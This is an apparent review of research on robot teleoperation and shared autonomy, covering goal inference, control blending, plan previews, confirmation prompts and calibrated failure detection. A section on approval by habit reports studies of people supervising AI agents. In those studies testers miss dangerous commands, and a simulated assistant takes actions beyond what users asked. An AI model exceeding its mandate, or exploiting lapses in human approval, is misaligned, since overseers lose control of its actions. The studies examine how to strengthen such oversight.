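*Fast Explicit-Input Assistance for Teleoperation in Clutter* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared stated goals with inferred ones in scenes where the operator's goal is hard to guess. Twenty people steered a simulated arm with a 3D mouse, a puck that can be pushed and twisted in every direction. They had to pull blocks of particular colours out of a jumble and stack them.

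Each person operated the arm in three ways: without help, with inferred goals, and with stated goals. In the inferred version, the software looked at the gripper's recent path and proposed the grasp that best explained that path. In the stated version, the operator pointed the gripper at a block like a laser pointer, and the software proposed a grasp near that spot. Both versions showed the proposal as a transparent "ghost" gripper, and the arm moved to it only while the operator held down a button.

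| | Stated goal | Inferred goal | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed picks (mean) | 1.13 | 2.48 | 4.22 |
| Failed placements (mean) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Workload (seven-point scale) | 3.42 | 3.77 | 4.33 |

There were fewer than half as many failed picks when people stated their goal as when the system inferred it. People also felt more in control of the suggestions when they stated the goal, rating this 4.70 out of 7 against 3.44. The other differences between stated and inferred goals are weaker than the paper's summary implies. Stated goals significantly reduced workload and were significantly preferred only when compared with no help at all. Participants tended to finish more often with stated goals, but this difference could be due to chance.

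Part of the gain in picking up blocks may come from the grasps available to each version rather than from how people expressed the goal. The pointing version searched thousands of possible grasps around the chosen spot, while the inferring version chose from a fixed set aligned with the blocks. Walker and colleagues gave the pointing version no such search for placing blocks, and the two versions performed almost equally on that task. A fairer test would give both versions the same set of grasps.

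On the other hand, when the system in this experiment guessed the wrong goal, it only drew a ghost in the wrong place. The worst failure of inferred goals, in which the arm pulls towards the wrong object, could not happen. Stated goals might have a larger advantage over a system that acts on its guesses.

### When the robot usually fails

Unlike the robots discussed so far, the one that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SAPS* mostly failed to do its part. It ran a vision-language-action model called π0.5. Such models work well in scenes that resemble their training data but often fail in others. The operator could correct the model at any time by pushing a gamepad stick, and the robot went back to the model's commands when the operator released the stick.

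Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two commands, all using the blending rule from earlier sections, in which α is the robot's share of control. With takeover, α drops to 0 whenever the operator touches the stick. With equal blending, it drops to 0.5. The third method sets α by how far the two agree:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the operator's command and the model's. The model's share of control, α, is about 0.998 when the two commands point the same way, half at a right angle, and about 0.002 when they point in opposite directions, which leaves the operator with nearly all the control.

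Fourteen people used the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the real arm through a webcam and had 50 seconds for each attempt.

| Success rate | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Steering alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blending by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
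| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Giving this robot an instruction and leaving it alone was much worse than steering it. By the arithmetic above, even letting the real robot try first wouldn't have saved time at any success rate, because its successful attempts took 44.8 seconds on average, compared with 42.4 seconds for successful steering.

Combining the two did better than either alone. On the real arm, people intervened less than half of the time, and workload fell from 53.8 with steering to between 36 and 41 with the combinations. Nobody ranked steering first. Equal blending gained nothing in simulation, probably because one task required the operator to push steadily against the model. If the operator commands 10 cm per second to the left and the model 10 cm per second to the right, the gripper stands still under equal blending. Blending by agreement solves this case but has trouble when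 the two commands are at right angles. If the model is moving the gripper past one side of an obstacle and the operator pushes across that path, the average of the two sensible movements may lead into the obstacle.

The time limit makes steering look worse than it is. Successful steering took 42.4 of the allowed 50 seconds, so some of the failures may have been people who ran out of time. In a separate simulated test with expert operators, Zhou and colleagues tripled the limit for steering, and success on individual steps rose from 47% to 87%. The model alone succeeded on 91% of steps there, because the scenes were closer to its training data. The same kind of model therefore did much worse than steering in one setting and better in another. Whether to give a robot a goal depends heavily on whether it was trained on similar tasks, which an operator looking at a screen may be unable to tell.

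### Help with the last millimetre

Fitting a gear onto a shaft requires more precision than picking up a cup, which allows a centimetre or so of error, and it's hard to specify with a tap how the parts should slide together. For work like this, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, left the steering to the operator and added a "copilot" that adds a small correction, limited in size, to the operator's command before it is sent to the robot.

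The copilot learned by trial and error in simulation. It needed a human partner, but real people are too slow for the many attempts this takes. Sha and colleagues therefore built a stand-in operator from less than five minutes of recorded human steering. At each step, the stand-in finds recorded moments similar to the current one and replays what the person did next. Random disturbances during training get the copilot used to clumsy partners.

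Sixteen people then tested it on a real arm, which they steered by moving a small replica arm. Twelve novices each either meshed gears or inserted a peg, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. All parts fitted with less than a millimetre to spare. Success rates rose on all three tasks, completion times generally fell, and participants reported lower workload. Sha and colleagues report the largest gain, up to 30%, for the nut, which four people attempted five times with each method. If the 30% means percentage points, that is six more successes in 20 attempts.

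Besides helping operators finish more often, the copilot made their recordings more useful for training robots. Sha and colleagues trained robots to mesh gears by imitating equal numbers of successful human attempts, made either with the copilot or by plain steering. The robot trained on copilot-assisted attempts inserted the gear in 9 of 20 trials, and the one trained on plain steering in none. The assisted movements were evidently smoother and more consistent.

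This is shared control, not tap-to-act, but a tap-to-act system could use a similar approach after the grasp. The operator could tap to choose the gear, then guide the insertion by hand while software controls the alignment.

### Skilled operators gain less

Most of these participants were beginners at the controls, and beginners have the most to gain. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah tested experienced operators in *Experimental assessment of human-robot teaming for multi-step remote manipulation with expert operators*, and assisted planning still made the work faster. It also removed the significant effect of expertise, so operators of different skill performed more alike. The researchers call this a "performance equalizer". An organisation that employs both new and experienced operators might value that as much as the speed.

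Experts had less room to improve in the work of Zhou and colleagues. In ten simulated tasks, expert steering succeeded 98.8% of the time, while the three combinations of person and model succeeded between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time. The combinations were much faster, taking 11 to 13 seconds compared with 46 for steering. But on a real arm in the same room, where the operator could judge depth directly, steering succeeded in every trial of three tasks, while equal blending succeeded in only 80% of trials on closing a drawer. Assistance was significantly faster on only one of the three tasks, moving a marker pen off a plate.

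Help can also worsen the performance of someone who doesn't need it. Sha and colleagues tested their copilot with a simulated expert, scoring each attempt from 0 (no progress) to 1 (task finished). The expert scored 0.99 on inserting the peg alone and 0.93 with the copilot. On the harder nut task, the copilot raised the expert's score from 0.61 to 0.74. A different assistant, which pulled the expert's movements towards those of a trained policy, cut the nut score to 0.28.

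People also want more than performance from a robot. Zhou and colleagues visited a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robots and used large joysticks that he moved with his shoulders. On the real arm, assistance made him about 15% faster with the same success rate, but he still ranked steering first. He rated the workload of steering at 27.5, against 37 to 44 for the assisted methods, whereas the 13 other participants reported a higher workload for steering. He had no training with the assistance and wasn't told which method was active, so he may have found it hard to predict. He may also have just liked being in control.

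### A robot at home, driven by muscle signals

Giving goals should help most when the operator can send the robot only a few simple commands. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*. They made fabric sleeves, each with 128 electrodes, that pick up the faint muscle signals a paralysed forearm still produces when the person tries to move. Two people with quadriplegia tested the gesture recognition, and one of them then used the system at home for 12 days.

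In the second week, software recognised five gestures of his left hand and three of his right, counting rest as a gesture. He had to use these to drive a wheeled robot, raise and extend its arm, turn its wrist and work its gripper, so he switched between three sets of controls. He could also ask for help by voice. If he named an object, the robot helped him line it up with that object, and if he named a room, it followed a planned route there while he held the "forward" gesture. He controlled the final approach and the grasp himself.

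The help was most useful over longer distances. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds with steering alone and an average of 517 seconds with help. This compares only one steered trip with two assisted ones. The assisted trips came in the last two days, so practice may explain part of the gap. In his daily task of bringing a cup to his mouth, completion times varied 2.3 times as much with steering alone as with automatic alignment.

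For some jobs close by and in clear view, steering was as fast as assistance, because he could correct the gripper's position from the camera pictures. Steering was clearly faster in one job, where assistance took 1.25 minutes longer, partly because the robot mistook a two-coloured cup for the lid he had asked it to find. The real lid was outside the camera's narrow view. Giving goals also took skill, and he got better at it as he found out what the robot tended to confuse. He learned to put things where the camera could see them and to use more exact words, such as "cup with lid" instead of "cup".

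### Who took part, and what nobody measured

People who operate robots for a living are nearly absent from these experiments. The 17 participants in the swabbing experiment who described their background were all students, as were all 16 of Sha's participants, and many of Walker's were roboticists. This could bias the results in either direction. Students are new to the controls, so they probably gain more from assistance than a trained bomb technician would. But many are also young and used to computer games, so they might cope with steering better than an older plant worker on the first day of training.

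The sessions were short, which probably favours giving goals, because people can quickly learn to click on an object but take much longer to master steering. Sha's participants had five minutes to get used to each method, and Walker's whole session lasted an hour at most. At the end of the home study, the man with the muscle-signal sleeves was still getting about 33 seconds faster at the cup task each day with steering alone.

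The experiments measured finished tasks, collisions, time and workload. They rarely tested whether operators noticed when the robot was about to make a mistake, although that is largely why a person who gives goals is there, and watching instead of steering may make mistakes harder to notice. Zhou's robot failed so often that anyone would have watched it closely. The harder case is a robot that almost always succeeds, which short experiments are badly suited to testing. Suppose a robot chooses a bad grasp once in a hundred attempts. At the pace of Leeper's own-grasp group, one person makes about 19 successful grasps in three ten-minute rounds, and has roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing an error in that many attempts. A group of 12 would see about two errors in total, far too few to tell how often people catch one.

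## What should the screen show before and during an action?

What the screen shows largely determines whether an operator can recognise a rare bad grasp, preferably before the arm moves.

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen can show | A mistake this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which target the robot has selected | An outline around one valve | The outline is on the valve next to the right one |
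| How the arm will get there | A moving copy of the arm | The elbow will hit a pipe |
| How likely the choice is to be right | A confidence score, or the runner-up | Two valves score almost the same |
| What the robot is doing now | The current step in a list | The robot is about to turn a wheel it hasn't gripped |
| How to stop it | A stop button that is always visible | None, but stopping limits the damage from the others |

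### Previews before the arm moves

The red and green virtual gripper in Leeper and colleagues' interface is a simple preview, but its colours meant different things in different strategies. When people moved the gripper through waypoints, green meant only that the gripper could reach the pose, and they had to avoid collisions on the way themselves. When people placed a final grasp, green also meant that the software had found a collision-free path. Green did not mean that the gripper was on the right object in either case.

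Colours also vary between interfaces. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a transparent arm that is blue when a pose is feasible and red when it is infeasible or hard to reach. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes an interface for people with severe motor impairments. While the cursor hovers over a control, a yellow gripper shows where the command would send the real one. Once the user sends the command, a green gripper marks the goal. Green means "possible" on one screen and "already under way" on another, which could confuse an operator who switches between robots.

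A virtual gripper shows where the real one will end up, but not how the arm will get there. *Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Allspaw and Yanco, 2021) describes a headset interface that shows both. The operator places numbered copies of the gripper in a 3D model of the robot's surroundings and sets how far the fingers should close at each one. A copy turns orange if it is beyond the arm's length, and red if the planner can't find a way to reach it. If planning succeeds, a turquoise copy of the robot acts out the whole movement, and the operator approves, changes or rejects the plan. LeMasurier and colleagues had not yet tested the design on users, so it's unclear how often people would spot a bad path.

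Showing the whole path at once saves the user the time of watching a movement play out. *ReachVox* (2025) tried this with a row of semi-transparent robot arms along the path. Six people in a pilot study found that the arms helped them judge how much space the robot would take up. But the arms also cluttered the picture and hid important parts of the workspace, and the main study left them out. *ERUPT* (2025) describes a less cluttered alternative, in which a single virtual robot moves along the path and a separate button sends the plan to the real one.

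Previews are most valuable when a failure can't be undone. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, one team used a series of preset motions for the task of getting its humanoid robot out of a car. A fall would have lost the competition, so the team inspected a preview of the next motions before running them, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*.

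### Approving a plan

*Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (Billings, Pizarro and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for collecting samples from the seafloor, including inside an active undersea volcano near Santorini. The operator picks a tool that the software has detected and marks the sampling place in a 3D view. At each step of the job, the screen shows the planned motion, and the arm moves only after the operator confirms it. The operator can also stop any motion immediately.

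In tests on land with the same kind of arm, some grasps failed even though the operator had approved them, because the software had misjudged the position of the tool's handle. The operator could recover from every failed step without steering the arm. Working in steps still helped in these cases, because the operator could deal with a failed grasp before the robot continued.

In *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021), the operator draws a longer plan over the camera picture. To clear four screws from a board, for example, the operator drags a box around them, ticks "loosen" and "move" in that order, and drags a handle to where they should go. An arrow on the picture shows the planned move. A list at the side, called the "Game Plan", shows how the software has interpreted the drawing. The operator checks this list before sending the plan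 and then uses it to follow the robot's progress.

Eighteen engineering students tried the drawing interface remotely, with a lag of about a second. They also tried a point-and-click interface that ran one action at a time, and one in which they typed coordinates for the gripper. Both drawing and clicking led to better task scores, lower workload and higher usability ratings than typing coordinates. Drawing a plan was not significantly better than clicking on any of these measures, though participants preferred it. The main safety argument for the Game Plan is that people can catch misinterpreted steps in it, but the experiment didn't measure how many they caught.

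A drawing also leaves out physics. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes an interface for a two-armed robot in which the user first runs the plan on a simulated copy and steps through the result. The user can see, for instance, whether a bowl released at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off the side. The preview is only as reliable as the simulation's values for weight and friction.

### What a preview can hide

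The software draws the preview from the same measurements it uses to plan the movement, so an error can affect both in the same way. Depth errors are especially hard to see. Suppose the rim of a valve is 2 m from the camera, but the robot estimates 3 m. The virtual gripper still appears exactly over the rim in that camera's picture, because both points lie on the same line from the lens. The only clue is that the gripper looks a third smaller than it should.

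A second camera off to one side would show the gripper well behind the valve. This is a safer check than rotating a 3D model on the screen, which may not help because the model can contain the same depth error. The model could place both the valve and the gripper a metre too far away, so that they appear perfectly aligned.

A preview can also go out of date. Klein and colleagues' software draws its outline on a snapshot from the moment of the first click, and Billings and colleagues' system assumes that nothing in the scene moves until the arm has finished. Assuming a still scene is reasonable for a valve on a fixed pipe, but not for a hanging hose, which can swing.

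Even experts miss errors in the plans they approve. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent before acting. In each descent, either the instructions from air traffic control had incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry them out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice these problems, particularly under time pressure. They were especially poor at detecting errors in how an instruction would be carried out, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected.

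Robot operators may have the same difficulty. They know which valve they want closed but have only a vague idea of how the arm should reach it. A preview should therefore show everything the robot will do, including movements the operator didn't ask for, such as stepping sideways to make room for its arm.

### While the robot is moving

Once the robot is moving, the operator has little time to read. LeMasurier and colleagues use a short status line that shows the current waypoint number and the total. The green gripper in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* stays at the goal until the real gripper gets there, so the operator can see whether the gap is still closing.

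A stop button takes effect only after the operator has noticed the problem and the signals have travelled both ways:

distance before stopping ≈ speed × (time to notice and press + loop delay)

If the gripper moves at 10 cm per second, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the loop delay is half a second, the gripper travels 20 cm before it starts to brake. At 2 cm per second, it travels 4 cm. Slowing the arm near the target therefore makes the stop button more useful, whatever else the screen shows.

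In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues tested what to show during a movement, using a shared-control robot at the University of Utah. The robot inferred its user's goal from the joystick and the gripper camera. It then blended its own command with the user's, giving its own more weight as its confidence rose.

Twenty-five people, with an average age of 28, did two tasks. In the shelving task they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, six objects lay in a cluttered space, and they had to put three of them into the right recycling bins in a set order. Everyone did each task in six ways:

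- **Plain steering.** The robot gave no assistance.
- **No feedback.** The robot assisted without indicating its inferred goal.
- **Simple visual.** A tablet showed a box around the inferred target.
- **Detailed visual.** The tablet showed boxes around all the candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green.
- **Simple spoken.** A voice named the target whenever it changed.
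- **Detailed spoken.** The voice named every candidate with a confidence above 40%, and gave the figure.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the user's in both tasks, and they reduced how often the inferred goal switched. The inference software was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people moved the joystick once they knew what the robot had inferred. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, so adding the full set of probabilities brought no reliable gain.

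Trust rose significantly only with the simple visual display in the sorting task, from 4.56 without feedback to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In the shelving task, trust with the same display rose from 4.40 to 5.28, but this wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two increases are nearly equal, so they are weak evidence that the display affects trust differently in the two tasks. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, since the robot identified the goal correctly more often when people had feedback.

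Preferences differed much more clearly:

| Preferred interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 4% | 8% |
| No feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Simple visual | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed visual | 52% | 16% |
| Simple spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed spoken | 0% | 8% |

Thirteen of the 25 people preferred the detailed visual display for shelving, but only four preferred it for sorting, and 12 chose the single box for that task. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers". People found detailed speech distracting, particularly when the robot's inference kept changing. Some liked the short spoken cues because the cues let them keep watching the arm, but that would matter less to a remote operator, who is already looking at a screen.

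The study measured agreement about the goal, not mistakes prevented. It also tested inferred goals, whereas a tap-to-act operator has already stated the target, so the box would mostly help them notice a misplaced tap or a bad outline.

### How much detail helps

The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an operator might need to know about an intelligent machine into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The right-hand column applies the report's levels to the valve.

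| Level | What the operator learns | At the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and plans | It will grip valve 4 from the left |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the plan | A pipe blocks the way from the right |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | The grip has an 85% chance of holding |

Operators don't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect more information to always increase trust, since a good display should make people trust an unreliable robot less. They judge a display by whether operators accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its wrong ones, which the trust ratings from Utah don't measure.

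*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on decisions of this kind. Participants directed simulated teams of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the software recommended a main plan and a backup. They did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always followed it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

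Performance and trust rose with each level of information, without a measurable increase in workload or response time. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, people were best at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when they had all three levels. In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, performance was again best with the most information, but people took longer to respond.

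More detail didn't always help. The review also describes a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Showing the robot's predictions improved people's understanding of what it was doing, but also showing its uncertainty did not improve their understanding further. In another experiment, software called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy. Giving a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made people less likely to accept bad suggestions uncritically. Adding the age of the information, such as "1 hour", cancelled this benefit. People performed worse with no reason or with the extra detail than with the reason alone, but they reported more trust.

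The Utah results are compatible with Mercado's. Mercado's participants compared plans before anything happened, while those in Utah steered an arm as the probabilities changed. The detailed displays in Utah also added only probabilities, not reasons or predicted consequences, so they tested a small part of Chen's model. Together, the experiments support showing reasons and likely outcomes while the operator is choosing a plan, and little more than the target and current step once the arm is moving. However, Mercado's software was wrong far more often than a useful robot would be, which gave people a strong incentive to read the details.

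### Approval by habit

A confirmation step catches mistakes only if the operator checks the plan, and people may stop checking after approving hundreds of correct ones. The best experimental evidence on this comes from outside robotics, in studies of people supervising AI agents that write and run software.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who had to approve an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

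Habit may explain part of these results, but not all of them, because 83% of testers missed the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. If people who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later results, which may explain some of the decline. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Robot operators might do considerably better, because a picture of an arm about to hit a pipe may be easier to judge than a line of code.

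Other evidence suggests that the content of prompts matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites Akhawe and Felt's finding that the effectiveness of security warnings depends strongly on their design, and Böhme and Köpsell's finding that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. A robot that shows the same "Execute?" box every time invites the same response.

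### Keeping prompts for steps that matter

The usual advice is to ask for confirmation less often, and only for consequential steps. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The paper suggests showing whether an action can be undone and requiring stronger confirmation if it can't. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that users no longer want to be asked, since they may just be tired or in a hurry.

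A simple calculation supports asking selectively. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability p, the operator catches the error with probability c, and each check takes a time t. If L is the time lost to a mistake, the check saves time on average when

L > t / (p · c)

If a robot makes one error in a hundred steps, and an operator spends five seconds checking each step and catches half the errors, checking saves time only when a mistake would delay the work by more than about 17 minutes. If habit reduces the catch rate to 5%, the delay would have to be nearly three hours. Checking every small movement may therefore waste time and also make the operator worse at checking the movements that matter.

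But asking less often doesn't guarantee that people will pay more attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a software assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

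The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The remaining prompts were about the kinds of action that seem to deserve one. The two designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the worse result. Eighteen actions are also too few to show much about fatigue. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people automatically examine prompts more carefully when they get fewer.

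Approving a whole plan may hold people's attention better than approving single commands. Users of Anthropic's coding tool reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably need changing more often, which could explain part of the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but interrupt them more. Relying on interruption can work for a robot when it moves slowly and the early signs of trouble are visible, but not when the harm happens the moment the gripper closes.

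For the valve, the robot could move its camera and bring its arm to a safe distance without asking. The operator would confirm the plan before the gripper makes contact, and again before the wheel turns, with the valve's number and the direction and amount of turn on the screen. Some robots also ask for help when their confidence is low, but this doesn't catch mistakes they make with high confidence.

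## When should the robot ask for help or hand back control?

A robot that asks for help too often saves the operator little work over steering it directly, but one that asks too rarely can make errors the operator may not notice. A robot that asks whenever its confidence is low needs a sensible threshold. One way to set this threshold is to compare the robot's confidence with its accuracy on past cases with known answers.

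### A threshold from past cases

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in words. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five by letter, as in a multiple-choice test, and KnowNo treats the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

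The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. People collect past cases, mark the right option in each, and give each case a score:

score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option)

A high score means the model assigned low confidence to the right option. For N past cases and a tolerated error rate ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. In a new case, the robot keeps every option to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

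Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75, so the robot keeps only options with a confidence of at least 25%. An operator tells it to close "the valve next to the pump", and the model gives 60% to the left valve and 30% to the right one. The robot keeps both options and asks which valve the operator means. If the model had given them 85% and 10%, the robot would have closed the left valve without asking.

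This works because a new case of the same kind as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option survives. The argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate, but the robot asks more questions when the model is less accurate. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 for one set of tasks, 87% of plans were still correct, but the share of cases that triggered a question rose from 67% to 86%.

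If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole job would succeed only 59% of the time. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the error target applies to the complete plan.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the choice of a step but not its physical execution. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot with an arm, which picked up objects in an office kitchen and put them in a drawer or the right waste bin. The plan was correct in 87% of cases, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. Without help, 62% of plans were correct. The robot asked 67 questions per 100 cases to get 25 more plans right, or about 2.7 for each mistake avoided. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary work might need fewer questions.

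The guarantee also assumes that the operator always answers correctly. If the operator got one answer in 20 wrong, a robot that asked for help in 67% of cases would lose about three more percentage points.

The error rate is an average over all cases, so a low rate doesn't rule out frequent mistakes in the dangerous ones. One of the kitchen instructions was to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. If such dangerous cases made up 5% of the total, the robot could get every one wrong and still meet a 10% error target. An operator could calibrate dangerous steps separately, but would need enough past cases of each kind of step.

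A stricter target also needs more cases. A 1% target needs at least 99 past cases, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With exactly 99 cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest score among them, so a single odd case determines it. Finding enough past cases that resemble the work ahead is harder than labelling them. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half.

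The 90% figure applies only if the robot works in conditions that resemble those it was calibrated on. If engineers calibrate it on clean, labelled valves and then send it to a plant where rust has covered the labels, it may ask for help more often, but it may also be confidently wrong more often.

### Asking a question or asking for a takeover

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned model of the scene predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words and compares them with the instruction. Conformal prediction decides which results to keep, along with the option "none of the above".

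If only one movement's result remains, the robot carries out that movement. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as whether the cup belongs in the clean bin or the dirty one. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to correct its movement by hand, and later learns from these corrections.

With Yuan and colleagues' method, people intervened during 6% of the steps when the robot moved cups. They intervened during 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control model disagreed. When the robot inserted a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step, however long the answer took, and left out the time people spent watching, so the small gap between 5% and 6% probably understates how much attention their method saves.

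The experiments used diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random noise. Yuan and colleagues expect the method to work with vision-language-action models too. The robot queries the vision-language model only two or three times per task, so it can still drop a cup between checks without detecting the mistake.

### Detecting a failing movement

Some newer detectors monitor the movement itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models, which turn the camera picture and the instruction into long lists of numbers before they output a movement. These lists tend to differ when the robot is failing, and a small network computes a failure score from them in under a millisecond. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help.

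On simulated tasks the detector hadn't trained on, it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conformal prediction sets the threshold here too, but it uses only the scores of successful attempts. It therefore limits false alarms but not how many failures the detector misses. Even the limit on false alarms holds only if new attempts resemble the calibration attempts, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out, and nobody has data from unfamiliar tasks when setting the threshold.

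Detecting errors at the right time is also difficult. Checks that rely on camera images usually detect an error only once it is visible. The network in *SAFE* can react sooner, but it is trained with every moment of a failed attempt labeled as failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that this makes alarms come too early or too late.

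Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their detector only on the moments up to each failure. They then compared ordinary calibration, which limits only false alarms, with joint calibration, which also sets a minimum share of failures to catch in time. These are the simulation results when they allowed false alarms in at most 20% of successful attempts:

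| | Ordinary calibration | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, familiar tasks | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | 72.9% | 58.1% |
| False alarms, unfamiliar tasks | 37.2% | 15.5% |
| Failures caught in time, unfamiliar tasks | 61.8% | 37.0% |

On unfamiliar tasks, ordinary calibration gave nearly twice as many false alarms as it was supposed to allow. Joint calibration kept false alarms down, but the detector then didn't catch 63% of failures in time. Joint calibration also found an acceptable threshold in only 7 of 14 test runs, so its figures may come from the easier runs. It is still useful when it finds no threshold, because engineers then learn before deployment that the detector can't meet their targets.

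The results were weaker on a real robot arm. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones. Guessing at random at the start of each attempt would catch 20%.

False alarms matter more as robots get better. In the simulated tasks, 58% of attempts failed, so an alarm was usually right. If a robot instead failed in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the joint-calibration rates for familiar tasks still applied, the detector would catch about six failures in time and raise about 103 false alarms. An operator who finds nothing wrong after more than nine in ten alarms will probably stop checking carefully.

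Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector called FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both the camera image is unusual and the robot's planned actions are uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either sign is faster and misses fewer failures, and the paper suggests this version for robots that could hurt people or break expensive things.

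### Is the detector just measuring time?

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because, in many tests, a successful attempt ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out. An unusually long attempt is therefore probably a failure, so a detector can score well by using elapsed time and ignoring the robot's movement.

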